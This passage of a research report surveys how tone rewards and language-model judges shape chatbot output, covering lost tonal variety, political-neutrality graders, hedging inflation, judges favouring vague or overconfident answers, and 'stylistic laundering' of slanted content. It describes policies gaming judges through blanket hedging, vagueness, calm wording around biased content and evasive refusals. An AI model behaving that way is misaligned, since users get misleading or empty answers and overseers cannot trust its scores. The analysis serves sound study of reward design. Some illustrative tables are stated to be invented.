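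This is among the best evidence that a reward for manner can produce a stock phrase in a widely used product, because it links the habit to a particular reward signal and particular training data. Checking answers one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because a single goblin in an explanation of a software error could be, in OpenAI's words, "harmless, even charming". The company noticed a fault only when it counted words across many conversations, and it knew which word to count because one researcher had mentioned it.

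Repeated mentions of goblins are easy to notice. If the same reward had favoured "Great question" or "it's worth noting", readers might have mistaken the increase for ordinary chatbot prose.

### How much variety is lost

Cases like these show that single phrases can spread, but not how much the range of tone narrows. Several studies have measured that range before and after post-training, the stages that turn a model of raw text into a chatbot. None isolates the effect of a reward for tone, so they show how much flattening a developer should expect before adding such a reward.

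Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared human and machine reviews of the same 742 books. They took ten reviews of each book from Goodreads, asked each language model for up to ten more, and had a classifier mark every review as positive or negative. The human reviews averaged above 0.95 for 2.8 percent of the books, on a scale where 1 means every review was positive. The share was 5.9 percent for the original Llama-2, a Meta model without chat training, and 44.7 percent for Vicuna, a version that other developers had fine-tuned on example conversations. It was 82.1 percent for Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

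Telling Llama-2-chat to write as various named people lowered its figure only to 58.1 percent. Making the sampling more random didn't close the gap either, and at high settings much of the text stopped making sense. The difference between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat suggests that RLHF makes the text more cheerful, although the two models also learned from different data. Some of the cheerfulness may reflect what people like to read. Wu and colleagues point out that the same narrowing is useful in programming, where it favours correct and efficient code. It is less useful for book reviews, which should include some negative ones when readers disliked the book.

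In fiction, tone drifts towards neutrality. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave the openings of published stories to four successive versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and compared their continuations with the published ones. A classifier assigned an emotion to each sentence. The table shows the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. Its last row shows how much style varies between stories, with human writers set to 1.

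| | Human writers | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Sentences of conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences of surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Variation in style between stories | 1 | 6.0 | 0.52 |

Before post-training, the model was melodramatic, so some calming was an improvement, but post-training made its writing much calmer than human writing. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage, while conflict and surprise, which drive most plots, faded.

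The final model also adapted less to the text it was continuing. Li and colleagues used two further collections, one of stories from writing workshops and one from a public website. The combined share of conflict and surprise differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the three collections in the human texts, but by 3.3 points in the final model's continuations. Five continuations of the same opening also resembled one another more than before.

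Reinforcement learning was not the main cause here, since variation in style fell before that stage began, from 6.0 to 0.84 during supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.49 during DPO. It was 0.52 after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The first drop also reflects a change in how the researchers prompted the model, and Li and colleagues don't claim to know which data or rewards caused the rest. They also didn't ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse.

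A developer who finds flat, repetitive answers after training with a tone reward can't assume that the reward caused them. *Mysteries of mode collapse* mainly discussed text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same reply each time, saying that there was no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. The post first attributed this to RLHF, then carried a correction saying that the model had apparently not been trained with it. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, lacked the problem, and that RLHF models sometimes gave more varied output than models without any such training.

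The same caution applies to summaries. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* reports that RLHF reduced the variance of sentiment in summaries by 30 to 40 percent compared with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Three people who read 50 pairs noticed the difference, and rated the RLHF summaries 2.1 for expressiveness and the supervised model's 3.4. The paper attributes the reduction mostly to the KL penalty.

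But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the measured variances. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the fine-tuned model, whose variance was 0.210, so a stronger penalty should bring the variance closer to that value. In the experiments it fell further away, from 0.184 at the weakest penalty to 0.121 and then 0.073 at the strongest. A penalty strong enough to prevent all change would keep the variance at 0.210, so either the variance rises again somewhere beyond the tested range, or something other than the pull made the text more uniform. The loss of variety is better supported than this explanation of it.

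### Neutrality as a goal in politics

Developers try to make their models neutral on political subjects, for commercial as well as principled reasons. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), an executive order by President Trump requires companies that sell chatbots to the US government to keep them free from political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic both published ways to measure such bias in late 2025. Both companies use a language model as a grader, and both had to find a way to distinguish balanced answers from evasive ones.

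OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
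- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a valid reason.

Under this grading, GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Even the reference answers the company wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

The scheme requires neutral content but, unlike uniform neutrality, does not require a flat tone. A model may match the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay the same.

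Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the two answers and separately grades even-handedness, whether the model acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses. Even-handedness means that both requests get helpful answers of similar depth and evidence, so three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

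The separate grades for even-handedness and refusals matter because a model that refused everything would treat both parties identically. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness and refused 5 percent of the time. Llama 4 scored 66 percent and refused 9 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 percent, and GPT-5 scored 89 percent.

Neither company says it trains on these scores, though OpenAI writes that it built its evaluation "to test and train" its models, which leaves the possibility open. Anthropic does use a related reward in what it calls character training, where reinforcement learning favours responses that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. An answer with no content fits that trait perfectly but doesn't fit another on the list, explaining different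 perspectives with nuance, so much depends on how a judge weighs the two.

Graders also disagree about answers that rely on stock phrases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so the researchers read the answers to find out why. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex and that people see it differently, while Claude marked such pairs down. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which one side received a clearly more persuasive answer.

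An occasional lapse of this kind does limited damage when the grader is used to compare finished models. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of the verdicts about even-handedness, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders in a similar test. The lapse would matter more if the verdicts were used as a training reward. "This is a complex issue on which people disagree" suits every political question, never favours a side and is easy for a chatbot to produce, so it fits Lyu and colleagues' description of a pattern with high exposure. A grader checking for OpenAI's five faults could penalise the sentence only by counting it as a refusal, since it expresses no opinion, amplifies nothing and covers both sides equally poorly.

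Human raters can reward evasion too. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues asked hired raters to pick the more harmless of two answers, and canned replies such as "I can't answer that" did well because they are perfectly harmless. A chatbot trained on these choices could become evasive and stay that way for the rest of a conversation. The researchers later told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. When raters judged this way, the score of the chatbot trained on the old preferences fell over the later stages of its training. It had probably been growing more evasive all along, which raters following the old instructions had treated as progress.

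### Telling good neutrality from the exploit

Many requests call for a neutral answer. Someone who asks how to fill in a tax form wants the steps. Li and colleagues object to flat fiction but accept that users of summaries want consistency. A chatbot with many millions of users could shift opinion on contested political questions more than any columnist, and users seem to value restraint on these questions. Harrison (2025) describes Stanford research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Harrison also reports that prompting can move many models to a more neutral stance that more users trust.

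A useful test of a model's tone is whether it changes with the situation. A low average level of emotion doesn't prove a fault, and neither does a single flat answer. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* gives the example of a teacher who wants clear explanations and sources and a caregiver who wants empathy and encouragement, with the facts the same for both. A neutral answer may suit the teacher, but the same model should write differently to the caregiver.

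This suggests a test in which people first rate, from 0 to 10, how warm a reply each of several messages calls for, and the developer then measures how warm the model's replies are. The figures below are invented.

| Message | Warmth that people want | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My father died last night." | 9 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| "I got the promotion!" | 7 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| "Which tax form do I need?" | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
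| "Should the state raise the minimum wage?" | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Models A and B have the same average warmth, and it is exactly what people want, so a monitor of average tone would pass both. The difference appears in the slope, the amount by which a model's warmth rises for each extra point that people want. With $w_i$ for the wanted warmth of message $i$, $t_i$ for the warmth of the reply, and bars for averages, it is

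$$b = \frac{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2}$$

Model A has a slope of 0.82. Models B and C both have a slope of 0, so the test detects both uniform neutrality and constant cheer. If the slope falls while a developer trains with a tone reward, the policy is adapting less to its users, even if every answer still scores well. Ordinary post-training also flattens tone, so to measure how much of the fall comes from the reward, the developer needs a second model trained the same way but without that reward.

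The column of wanted warmth is the weak point because labellers often disagree about tone, as Ziegler and colleagues found with "positive and happy". The messages should therefore be ones on which most people agree. Warmth should also be measured with something other than the judge that supplied the reward. Otherwise a policy could pass by learning to insert a few stock phrases, such as "I'm so sorry" or "Congratulations!", at the right moments instead of using one phrase everywhere. Counting how often the same sentence recurs across replies to different bereaved users would show this.

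The right degree of warmth is little evidence that an answer about the minimum wage is useful. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that the side itself would recognize and support. Readers can check this by reading only the model's answer and then writing down the best argument on each side. From a balanced answer, they could explain that a higher minimum raises the pay of people who keep their jobs, and that some employers may hire fewer people. They would have nothing to write if the answer said only that views differ. The test should also include a few questions with settled answers, because a model that is neutral for good reasons will still answer that bugs are real.

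## Hedging, vagueness and false confidence

A chatbot should say when it is unsure, so a developer might reasonably reward cautious wording. If the judge doesn't check whether the caution is warranted, the chatbot can earn the reward by hedging everything, a failure called hedging inflation. Most judges that researchers have tested, however, give lower scores to answers that admit doubt. Some also favour vague answers, which avoid being wrong without sounding unsure.

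### Three answers about a bridge

Suppose a user asks when the old bridge in their town was built. The year 1794 is carved on its central arch, but a letter from 1791 already complains about the bridge toll. The policy could give any of these answers:

- Justified uncertainty: "Probably 1794, the date carved on the arch. A letter from 1791 already mentions a toll, though, so the carving may record a repair."
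- Automatic caveat: "I may be mistaken, and you should always consult an expert, but the bridge was built in 1794."
- Vague wording: "The bridge dates from a time of growing trade in the region, and its present form reflects several periods of work."

The first answer is uncertain because the evidence conflicts, and it tells the user why. The caveat in the second would fit any statement at all, including that Paris is in France, so the user learns nothing from it about this bridge. The third gives no date, so no newly found document could prove it wrong. (On political questions, the stock sentence about a complex issue works in the same way.)

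One answer is often not enough to show whether a caveat is automatic. "I may be mistaken" is a useful warning if a model writes it only before its shakiest answers, rather than before every answer. A judge that reads one conversation at a time therefore can't tell whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it calls 70 percent certain are correct.

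### When constant hedging pays

Suppose the judge has a list of correct dates and a rubric that penalizes overclaiming. A right answer scores 1, with or without a caveat. A wrong answer scores 0 with a caveat and −1 without one. A vague answer scores 0.6, because it is on topic and contains nothing false. The table shows the average score for each kind of answer, depending on how likely the policy is to get the date right.

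| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Answer with caveat | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An answer with the caveat scores higher than the plain answer in every row, even when the policy is almost certain, because the caveat doesn't lower the score when the answer is right. On the hardest questions, the policy scores higher still by not giving a date.

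More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right, $h$ the points that a hedge costs on a right answer, and $s$ the points that it saves on a wrong one. Hedging raises the average score when

$$(1-p)\,s > p\,h$$

If $h$ and $s$ are both positive, hedging raises the expected reward only when $p$ is below $s/(s+h)$. In the table, $h$ is 0 and $s$ is 1, so hedging raises the expected reward whenever $p$ is below 1. If the judge took 0.25 points off a right answer for an unnecessary caveat, hedging would raise it only when $p$ was below 0.8.

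A judge that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can't set such a threshold. A hedge then changes the score by the same amount, $b$, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the policy scores highest by always hedging if $b$ is positive and never hedging if it is negative. Most judges of tone have this limitation because they assess how an answer sounds.

An ordinary model's hedges carry some information about whether its answers are right, which a reward of this kind can erase. Sadi and colleagues measured hedging rates of about 11 percent for right answers and 25 percent for wrong ones. If a judge added 0.1 points for any hedge, the best policy would multiply the odds of hedging by $e^{0.1/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the rates would rise to 48 and 71 percent. At $\lambda = 0.02$, they would rise to 95 and 98 percent,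 and users would learn almost nothing from a hedge. If the judge instead deducted 0.1 points, hedges would nearly disappear from both right and wrong answers.

### Judges that favour vague answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how judges treat five common faults of chatbot prose, including vagueness, which they take to mean making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For instance, a specific answer about exercise explains that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one lists weight, health and well-being.

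GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, following RATE's double-rewriting method. It first made the answer broader, so that it touched on more aspects of the subject without explaining any of them. It then made that version concrete by going into depth on the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. The judges compared the two rewrites. The 100 questions were about language technology research, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one.

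Four reward models chose the vague answer in about 61 percent of pairs on average. People chose it much less often, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Commercial models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did.

The questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers gave the human verdicts themselves. They agreed with one another more often on vagueness than hired raters did on the other four faults, but they also knew what the experiment was about. Layout may also explain part of the result. In the printed example, the vague answer is a list of points with headings, and in a separate test the models preferred structured answers 89.5 percent of the time.

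Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that labellers penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. Across all five faults, the presence of a fault correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. A reward model can therefore favour a fault that people mildly dislike.

To correct this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague. After further training on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models chose the vague answer about 30 percentage points less often and disagreed with people about 23 points less often. Training on vagueness, length and jargon together, with 500 pairs for each, reduced how often the models chose the vague answer from about 61 to 38.5 percent. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9 percent.

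The same rewriting instructions produced both the new training pairs and the test pairs, so some of the gain may come from recognizing GPT-4o's way of being vague. The experiment also didn't train a policy, so it doesn't show how vague one would become when trained against the original reward model, or how much the repair would help.

A rubric can have a similar flaw. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, includes an audit of its own scoring by five language-model judges. The rubric had counted replies such as "Are you asking about X or Y?" as engaged responses, although they answered nothing. Length correlated with score at 0.60 when the chatbot had no information to work from, but hardly at all when it had the facts. A chatbot that lacked the facts could apparently raise its score by writing more.

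### Judges that penalize doubt

A vague answer can still sound confident. Judges usually give lower ratings to answers that openly express doubt, even when those answers are correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with the EMBER benchmark. GPT-4o inserted common phrases of doubt or confidence into answers whose correctness people had already established, and annotators checked that the results read naturally. In the first task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted answers that GPT-4 had written.

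| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedging made four of the five judges less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the terms used above, $h$ is positive and $s$ is negative, so a policy trained on these verdicts should never hedge. The fifth judge, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted hedged answers slightly more often, but its increase on wrong answers was about five answers out of 156, so it may be due to chance.

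The hedges barely affected human annotators, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3 percent for the plain versions and 87.0 percent for the hedged ones. Phrases of confidence also lowered acceptance somewhat with most judges, though much less than phrases of doubt did.

The penalty for hedging depends on the form of the task. When GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, a hedge on the right one lowered its accuracy only from 93.3 to 88.3 percent. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 77.0 to 46.8 percent. The penalty can also reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6 percent of cases, but in only 22.8 percent after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

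These judges are old, and newer ones do better on a related test. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues added assertive wording only to the worse answer, as they had done with emotion. This overturned 5.9 percent of correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0 percent by Kimi-K2-Instruct, compared with 35.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.4 percent for Prometheus-7B. For the reward models, the figure ranged from 6.3 to 28.1 percent.

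Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a much larger effect in some of the same reward models. They started from the order in which a good judge should rank four versions of an answer:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ means the answer begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A direct correct answer should score highest and a direct incorrect one lowest.

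In tests of five reward models on four sets of questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, the reward model preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models, chose the direct wrong answer over the hedged correct one on 73.5 percent of the maths questions.

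That model had the lowest figure of any reward model in Zhou and colleagues' assertiveness test, at 6.3 percent. Answer length may explain the contrast. Fein and colleagues used answers of one short sentence, so the hedge made up much of the text. Zhou and colleagues used longer answers, which gave the judge more content to assess. If length is the reason, the pressure against hedging will be strongest on brief factual questions, where a user has few other clues about whether to trust the answer.

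The reward models did contain some information about when doubt was appropriate. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. On questions where a reward model had already ranked the correct answer first, it still scored the direct version of that answer higher, but on questions where it had been wrong, it now scored the hedged version higher. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 percent.

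### False confidence after training

A judge's bias against expressed doubt matters most if the policy learns from it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, examined both the judge and the trained policy. They first attached confidence scores (0 to 10) to otherwise identical answers. Reward models consistently favoured a high score over a low one, even on answers that people had rejected.

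The trained models showed the same preference for high confidence. On a set of commonsense questions, models that had only learned to imitate good answers gave a wide range of confidence scores, while versions also trained on preferences, with PPO or DPO, gave mostly high ones. In the researchers' own PPO runs, the models generally became more accurate but less calibrated.

Leng and colleagues then changed the reward in two ways. The first was to train the reward model further, so that high confidence raised the score of a preferred answer and lowered that of a rejected one. The second left the reward model alone. It removed the confidence statement, scored the rest of the answer, and adjusted that score $\hat r$ to

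$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $w$ was 2. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 receives 1.9 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.1 with a confidence of 0.1. For an answer that scores 0.5, the order is reversed, with 0.1 for high confidence and 0.9 for low.

Both changes gave better calibration than ordinary PPO, with similar or higher accuracy. With Llama3-8B on school maths problems, the first change reduced calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Adding requests for a confidence score while keeping the old reward model gave worse calibration than either change, so the reward was at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

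The experiment covers only numbers given on request, and a policy might learn something different about phrases such as "I think". The second method also assumes that better answers get higher scores. The tone judge from the meal-box example scores the bland answer above average, so the same formula would teach the policy to express high confidence in that answer.

Fein and colleagues ran a newer version of the confidence test, with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They checked whether reward models favoured higher confidence on the questions where they could identify the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for the worst. Removing the directions associated with confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the best one, evidently because the removal discarded useful information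 along with the bias. Removing the directions at half strength did not cause this damage.

### What decides the direction

The first thing to establish about a judge is whether it can check the answer. A judge with reliable access to the facts can penalise both needless doubt and unwarranted certainty, which rewards the policy for hedging selectively. Without that access, the judge can only favour or disfavour hedges in general, and the wording of the rubric may determine which.

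If a rubric for medical questions gives a point for advising the user to see a doctor and has no criterion against needless advice, the policy will probably learn to give that advice even for paper cuts. Moonshot concedes that its rules against disclaimers and hedging may cause the opposite problem by favouring unwarranted confidence. If no rule covers hedging, the score depends on the judge's own bias, which was against hedging in most of the tests above. A length penalty can discourage hedging further, because hedges add words.

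Vagueness needs its own criterion. If a reward model gives low scores to "I'm not sure" and high scores to broad statements, an uncertain policy gets the most reward by neither expressing doubt nor committing to an answer, as in the third answer about the bridge. This is an inference from separate tests of judges, but it suggests that a drop in hedging is poor evidence of better answers, because the policy may have replaced "probably 1794" with "a time of growing trade".

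### Measuring justified caution

Developers can use calibration scores to distinguish selective doubt from habitual hedging if they use more than one score. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the stated confidence carries no information.

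Four invented policies each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 81 right. The selective policy gives 95 percent confidence on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 60 percent on the other 40, of which it gets 24 right. The other three policies each give the same confidence on every question.

| Policy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0 | 0.77 |
| Always "60 percent" | 0.21 | 0.50 |
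| Always "100 percent" | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Always "81 percent" | 0 | 0.50 |

Calibration error detects the policy that always hedges and the one that is always confident, but the last policy gets a perfect score even though it states the same confidence for every answer. Only the AUC shows that this stated confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. When a policy hedges in words, a developer can compare the accuracy of its hedged and unhedged answers. If they are equally accurate, the policy's hedges don't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong.

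Neither score applies to a vague answer, which states no confidence and makes no claim to check. If the tester leaves such answers out, vagueness improves the results. Suppose the selective policy gave vague replies to its 40 difficult questions. Scored on the remaining 60, it would have a calibration error of zero, and its accuracy would rise from 81 to 95 percent, even though it answered fewer questions. Testers therefore need to report the share of questions that receive a checkable answer alongside the calibration scores.

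## Better wording around the same content

Stylistic laundering removes only the words that lowered the score of a biased, hostile or wrong answer, and leaves the content unchanged. The new version often reads better, so someone who checks a few samples may mistake it for progress.

### A calm account of a bus strike

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a strike at the town's bus company, and the source articles contain six important facts. Three help the company's case: it offered a 4 percent pay rise, the strike has cancelled 300 journeys, and the company lost money last year. The other three help the drivers' case: they have had no rise for three years, the offer would have ended their paid breaks, and they have kept the hospital buses running. The policy samples three summaries:

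- Hostile: "Greedy drivers have thrown a generous 4 percent rise back in the company's face. Their strike has wrecked 300 journeys, hospital buses included, at a firm that lost money last year."
- Calm: "Drivers declined a 4 percent pay rise and began a strike that has cancelled 300 journeys, including hospital services. The company lost money last year."
- Blunt: "This strike is a rotten mess. The drivers have had no rise for three years, and they turned down 4 percent because it would have cost them their paid breaks. 300 journeys are gone, though the hospital buses still run. The company lost money last year."

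| Check | Hostile | Calm | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment close to neutral | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Civility (no insults or heated words) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Coverage: company's facts | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Coverage: drivers' facts | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Accuracy: true claims | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The calm summary has the same omissions as the hostile one and repeats its false claim about the hospital buses. A reward for tone would still reinforce the calm summary over the blunt one, even though only the blunt one explains why the drivers are on strike. The calm summary may mislead more people than the hostile one, because readers who see the word "greedy" can at least tell that the writer has taken a side.

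In research on news, *NeuS* (2022) distinguishes lexical framing bias, which is sensational or misleading language, from informational framing bias, which is a slanted selection of information. In the news articles that *In Plain Sight* (2019) analysed, the large majority of the passages marked as biased were informational, and 48.7 percent of the informational bias was inside quotations. A policy could therefore keep its own sentences civil and still slant a text by quoting an angry passenger.

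Nobody can check a summary's coverage by reading the summary alone. Van den Berg and Markert (2020), in *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, found that a classifier detected informational bias better when it also had other publishers' articles about the same event. A judge of tone that is given only the answer has no other text to compare it with, so it cannot check coverage either.

Models sometimes fix the selection of facts before the wording, though. In *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021), models that learned to write neutral articles removed mostly informational bias, and the share of purely lexical bias hardly changed. The paper suggests that a loaded phrase is short and easy to miss in a neutral sentence, while a fact that only one side reports stands out when politically opposed articles are compared. A reward for calm language doesn't encourage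 a policy to make that comparison.

### When judges weigh style against substance

The strike example assumes a judge that scores only tone. Judges whose instructions also mention correctness can still give style more weight than intended. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied the Arena-Hard judge, which compares each chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. They asked the judge for its preference overall and on each of five criteria. They then measured how closely the scores on each criterion tracked the overall scores across chatbots, averaged over four judges.

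| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style is striking but doesn't prove that style determined the verdict. The same judge gave all the scores, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score.

A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from the highest-scoring chatbot in one way at a time and measured how much its score fell. Making the answers bland and repetitive lowered the score by 8 percent. Changing one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered it by 13 percent. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent, and giving them an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent.

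These changes differ in size as well as in kind, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected one fact. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may have missed some of the errors. But a policy trained against such a judge would face the same imbalance. Suppose the two losses multiply, so that an answer both sarcastic and wrong keeps 3.5 percent of the original score. Correcting the fact would raise that to 4 percent and removing the sarcasm would raise it to 87 percent, so the policy would gain nearly all of the available reward by changing its tone.

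Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, varied content as deliberately as style. They took 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions kept the substance and added grand claims or confident wording, while others removed the substance or introduced flawed logic. The judge scored a plainly written strong idea above a persuasively packaged weak one only 55.4 percent of the time. (Ties counted as failures, so this is not quite comparable with guessing.)

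The figure rose to 89.9 percent when a second model first gave the judge a description of the text's style and a warning not to reward rhetoric. With this help, the judge could evidently detect much of the difference in substance, but its scores still shifted with style almost as much as before, by an average of 0.501 instead of 0.566.

Judges can misgrade an answer for reasons other than its style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 mathematics solutions by real students that a judge had misgraded by at least two points, and rewrote them in a standard format with the same reasoning. The judge still misgraded 88.9 percent of them by at least two points. Stripping the style from every answer before judging would leave errors like these in place.

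### Style in human votes

Reward models learn from people's choices, which also respond to style. The largest public record of such choices comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site tried to separate a model's strength from its style. In simplified form, it fitted

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

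where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on votes. Each difference is relative, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold type at 0.019. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer wins about 56 percent of the time against an equally strong model. Removing these effects changed the ranking considerably:

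| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The features overlap. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers also contain more lists.

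*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added tone to the analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' responses into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

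The raw effects look larger, with very positive answers beating neutral ones in 64 percent of votes and negative ones in 78 percent. These figures also reflect every other difference between the answers, such as length and the quality of the models that write cheerfully. Even the adjusted coefficients come from observational data, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so they may still mix the effect of tone with that of quality.

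The votes favour a positive tone, but most language-model judges gave lower scores to emotional rewrites of maths answers, even cheerful ones. A policy may therefore raise its reward without changing the content, by adding enthusiasm for a reward model trained on votes or removing emotion for a prompted judge.

### A small policy that stronger judges overrated

A natural remedy is a judge that reasons about the answer before scoring it. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their gold-standard judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained policies with GRPO, using the smaller judges' scores as rewards.

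Training against direct judges, which score without reasoning, led to the usual overoptimization, in which the training judge's score climbed while the gold judge's eventually fell. Larger direct judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Both scores kept rising when the training judges were reasoning judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge (100 = perfect) | Policy's gold score |
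|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
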